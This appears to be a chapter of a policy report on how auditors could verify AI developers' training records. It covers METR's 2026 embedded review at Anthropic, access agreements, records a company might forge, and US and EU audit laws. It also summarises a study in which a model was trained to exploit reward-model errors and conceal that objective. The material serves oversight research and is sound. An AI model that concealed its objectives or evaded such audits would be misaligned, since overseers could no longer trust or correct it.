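Auditors need permission to read a developer's old logs. In late 2026 the developer itself nearly always granted it, under terms negotiated with each auditor. The best-documented case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how quickly the company was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's summary of its access, which lists metrics on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, along with benchmark scores, forecasts and interviews.

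METR was not looking for hidden training, so it had no need of most of the records that a reconstruction requires. The comparison still gives a fair idea of how much more a process auditor would have to ask for:

| Access needed | What the auditor does with it | What METR's summary lists |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler data | Matches every job to a declared run | Metrics on training compute |
| Bills and supplier accounts | Checks the scheduler against an outsider's record | Nothing |
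| Code repositories and final settings | Looks for undeclared data and stages | Nothing |
| Checkpoints | Traces the lineage and repeats segments | Benchmark scores for internal models |
| Storage logs | Finds jobs that read or wrote weights | Nothing |
| Interviews | Gets explanations for what the logs leave open | Interviews with relevant staff |

Access to the first five should be read-only, so that nobody can blame the auditor for a missing entry. The auditor should also query the systems directly, because an export contains only what the person who prepared it chose to include. A metric gives even less detail. For example, Anthropic could report its total training compute to within 1 per cent and still leave out a thousand small tuning jobs.

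### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

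METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR "confidently" ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR therefore used compute data to explain a trend, but an auditor searching for an undeclared job would need the individual entries that make up the totals.

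The private data revealed something that outsiders could not have found. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. It shared a private version with METR for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

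Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The report opens with that disclosure, and a table lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see which important evidence was withheld, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what it shows.

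Bot Mutiny also reports that METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety work, but that Anthropic called off the check midway, before the evaluators reached a conclusion. This check was the part of the project closest to an account of Anthropic's compute. In September, Anthropic had listed compute allocation among the measures that embedded evaluators were meant to monitor. A process audit could not work if the company could withdraw a test halfway through, though dropping this check is not evidence of wrongdoing.

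The size of the team matters too. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people working for eleven weeks gives about 1,100 hours. If each unmatched scheduler job took two hours to investigate, the team could get through 550 of the 600 in the earlier example of a company with 10,000 jobs, leaving no time for code, checkpoints or interviews.

### The other arrangements of late 2026

The terms of METR's access at Anthropic have changed quickly. For METR's 2025 pilot review of a risk report, the company shared redacted and unredacted drafts and answered further questions in writing and in conversation. METR said afterwards that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the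 right to veto publication of the review but made no redactions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) describes newer terms. Anthropic has given a METR team "employee-like access" and cannot veto its reports, but can require narrow redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six evaluators use company equipment and workspace. SecureBio and Accenture are also evaluators, with less access and more limited rights to publish.

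Anthropic gives compute and training information as an example of what it can't share publicly, and offers evaluators deep access instead. This suggests that METR could see such records, but the company has not promised any particular log. A process auditor needs the supplier invoices, the scheduler's whole database and everyone's login history, but most employees of a large developer cannot read any of these, so "employee-like" access may not be enough.

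In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each assessor's access to training or compute records depends on the scope set in its own agreement.

In October 2026, METR proposed wider access, covering training transcripts and checkpoints. Evaluators normally use "transcript" to mean the text of a model's session, which is much narrower than Shavit's meaning, the full record of a run. Transcripts from reinforcement learning would help an auditor find biased graders or inserted answers, and checkpoints would let the auditor test a model's lineage. The auditor would still need scheduler and billing data to find out whether any other run took place.

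The widest agreement on external audits is also the least specific. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on 6 December that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary, with no deadline for the auditors to finish. The list of commitments does not name any training or compute records that the companies must hand over, so one company could keep its promise by showing its auditor scheduler logs and another by showing its auditor policy documents.

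### What the 2025 auditing game tested

The evidence usually cited for giving auditors training data comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed errors of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these errors and to avoid revealing its objective. The model also exploited errors that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

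Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They analysed the model's internal activity, searched the data and tried to draw out the behaviour by questioning the model. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find the objective.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from only four teams. If access had made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there would have been a one in four chance that it was the team without access. All three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the comparison cannot show how much each one helped.

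The data was also unusually revealing. It contained documents about the errors the model exploited, whereas the 400 conversations in style-v1 looked harmless and the number sequences used in subliminal learning experiments contain nothing a reader could find. Most importantly for a process audit, the researchers gave the teams the real training data. The game is therefore evidence for letting auditors read the declared data alongside the model. It did not test whether they could notice omitted data, which scheduler, billing and storage records are meant to reveal.

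### Secrecy and its costs

Developers have reasonable grounds for limiting access. The data mixture, learning rate and order of stages are among their most valuable secrets, and a declaration has to include them. Brinsa cites Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. People who worry about the speed of AI development might well share his concern about speeding up other laboratories.

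Security is the other reason. An auditor with a copy of a checkpoint is one more site that has to be protected, and it usually has a smaller security team than the developer. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it considered both near misses.

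Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside scientists should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but not to make the right call on hard scientific questions. Publishing evidence also lets companies learn from one another's safety work and makes it easier to spot an evaluator who is too friendly. Cotra accepts that intellectual property will require some redactions. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards is more suspicious, and in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* she expects redactions to become "a political and commercial question". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company may redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

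Limits on what an auditor may publish do less damage to a process audit than limits on what the auditor may see, because many of the findings are closer to counts than to judgements. An auditor could publish that a company ran 10,000 jobs, that 600 had no tracker entry and that three remained unexplained, and competitors would learn almost nothing about how to train a model. METR's main conclusion, by contrast, was a judgement drawn from evidence with several plausible readings, so readers lose a lot when the evidence is missing.

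One compromise is to let auditors read the records in a supervised room. In American patent cases, experts often read the other side's source code this way, on a computer without an internet connection and with a limit on how many pages they can print. The same arrangement would work for training code, configuration files and samples of data, but it would be awkward for AI reviewers. An auditor needs at least one AI reviewer from another developer, and that developer might not want its model's weights inside a rival's building. An open-weight model would avoid this problem but would be less capable.

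The auditor's checks could also run on the developer's machines. For sft-2, the auditor could write a short program that counts the tokens from each source and returns only the totals. The company could read the program beforehand to make sure it releases nothing else. The totals would still reveal the 4 million missing tokens, and the auditor would never see a conversation. But the company might run the program on a cleaned copy of the data. Hashes handed over before training help with this, and the auditor can also add a known discrepancy to a test copy and see whether the program reports it. Neither measure is enough if the person who controls the machine fakes the output.

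When evidence has to stay secret, the auditor can at least publish a list of what was left out. Lawyers do this with a privilege log, which describes each document they withhold without revealing its contents, and METR's table of redacted evidence is similar. For a process audit, the list should also include every request the company refused and every test it stopped.

### When the leaders supply the records

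If the culprit is an outside attacker, a lone engineer or an AI agent, the company's leaders want the auditor to succeed and will usually give access to whatever systems they can. If the leaders are the culprits, they choose which records the auditor sees, so the same clean record would be much weaker evidence that nothing improper happened.

A clean record is weaker evidence of innocence the more likely the suspect was to be able to make it look clean, as an example with invented probabilities shows. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody ran a hidden tuning job, and that an honest company's scheduler data would look clean 99 per cent of the time. If the suspect is a lone engineer who cannot edit the database, the data might still look clean 20 per cent of the time, so finding it clean lowers the auditor's suspicion from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. If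 the suspects are leaders who can order an administrator to edit the database, the data might look clean 95 per cent of the time, and finding it clean lowers the suspicion only to 0.96 per cent.

If a company's leaders may have forged records, the records that count against them are still useful evidence, because the leaders had no reason to forge those. So are records the leaders could not access, such as a cloud provider's own copy of an invoice. The auditor should also choose which jobs the company has to explain, because a company that picks the 100 jobs itself can leave out one it wants to hide.

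Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited about 30 AI companies, says auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. He also wants the audit team to match the development team role for role. But if managers choose who is interviewed, the auditor may meet only people who know nothing. Auditors would do better to draw names at random from the access records and interview those people without a manager in the room. Chiodo and Edwards also worry that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it harder to criticise them.

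Company leaders can also put pressure on the auditor. According to Bot Mutiny, METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Financial auditors face the same conflict of interest, and since 2002 American law has required an audit committee of independent directors, rather than the executives, to hire and oversee a listed company's auditor. The six companies in the White House agreement will aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. If such a committee appointed the process auditor and received the unredacted report, a chief executive could not quietly stop a test. The directors would still depend on executives for much of what they know, so the auditor would need a way to contact suppliers directly.

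### Legal duties on audits and records

By December 2026, four sets of rules covered large developers in the United States and Europe. The New York details come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), and the Illinois audit details come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

| Law | Dates | Independent audit | Documents required |
|---|---|---|---|
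| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not required | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Not required | A published safety framework, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | Every year from 2028 | Similar to California and New York |
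| European Union, AI Act | Documentation duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Not required, but the European Commission can evaluate a model itself | Technical documentation on training, data and compute |

California's law relies mainly on disclosure by companies. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes an approach in which developers are trusted to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the power to verify their claims. The law also protects whistleblowers, who may help more than any document if a company's leaders are responsible for the wrongdoing. None of this requires a company to show anyone its scheduler data.

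Illinois comes closest to requiring a process audit, because an independent auditor must review companies every year. How much auditors examine will depend on the standard they apply. If they test whether a company follows its own safety framework, they will check the training logs only where the company made a commitment about them in that framework. Two companies with the same gaps in their checkpoint records could therefore get different results if only one had promised to register every checkpoint.

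The EU has the strongest requirements for training records. A provider of a general-purpose model must keep documentation of its training process, data and compute up to date, and give it to the regulator on request. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. The Commission can also demand access to a model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses. No voluntary arrangement gives an auditor that much power. But the developer writes the documentation as a summary, and may estimate the compute figure with a 30 per cent margin of error.

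How long records last could matter as much as who may see them. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, companies keep each version of the documentation for ten years after a model's release, but the logs auditors could check it against often last only weeks or months. If a company fine-tunes a model in March 2027 and its first Illinois audit begins in January 2028, a cluster that deletes job scripts after eight weeks will have lost them by May 2027, and Amazon's default history of administrative actions will have expired by the end of June.
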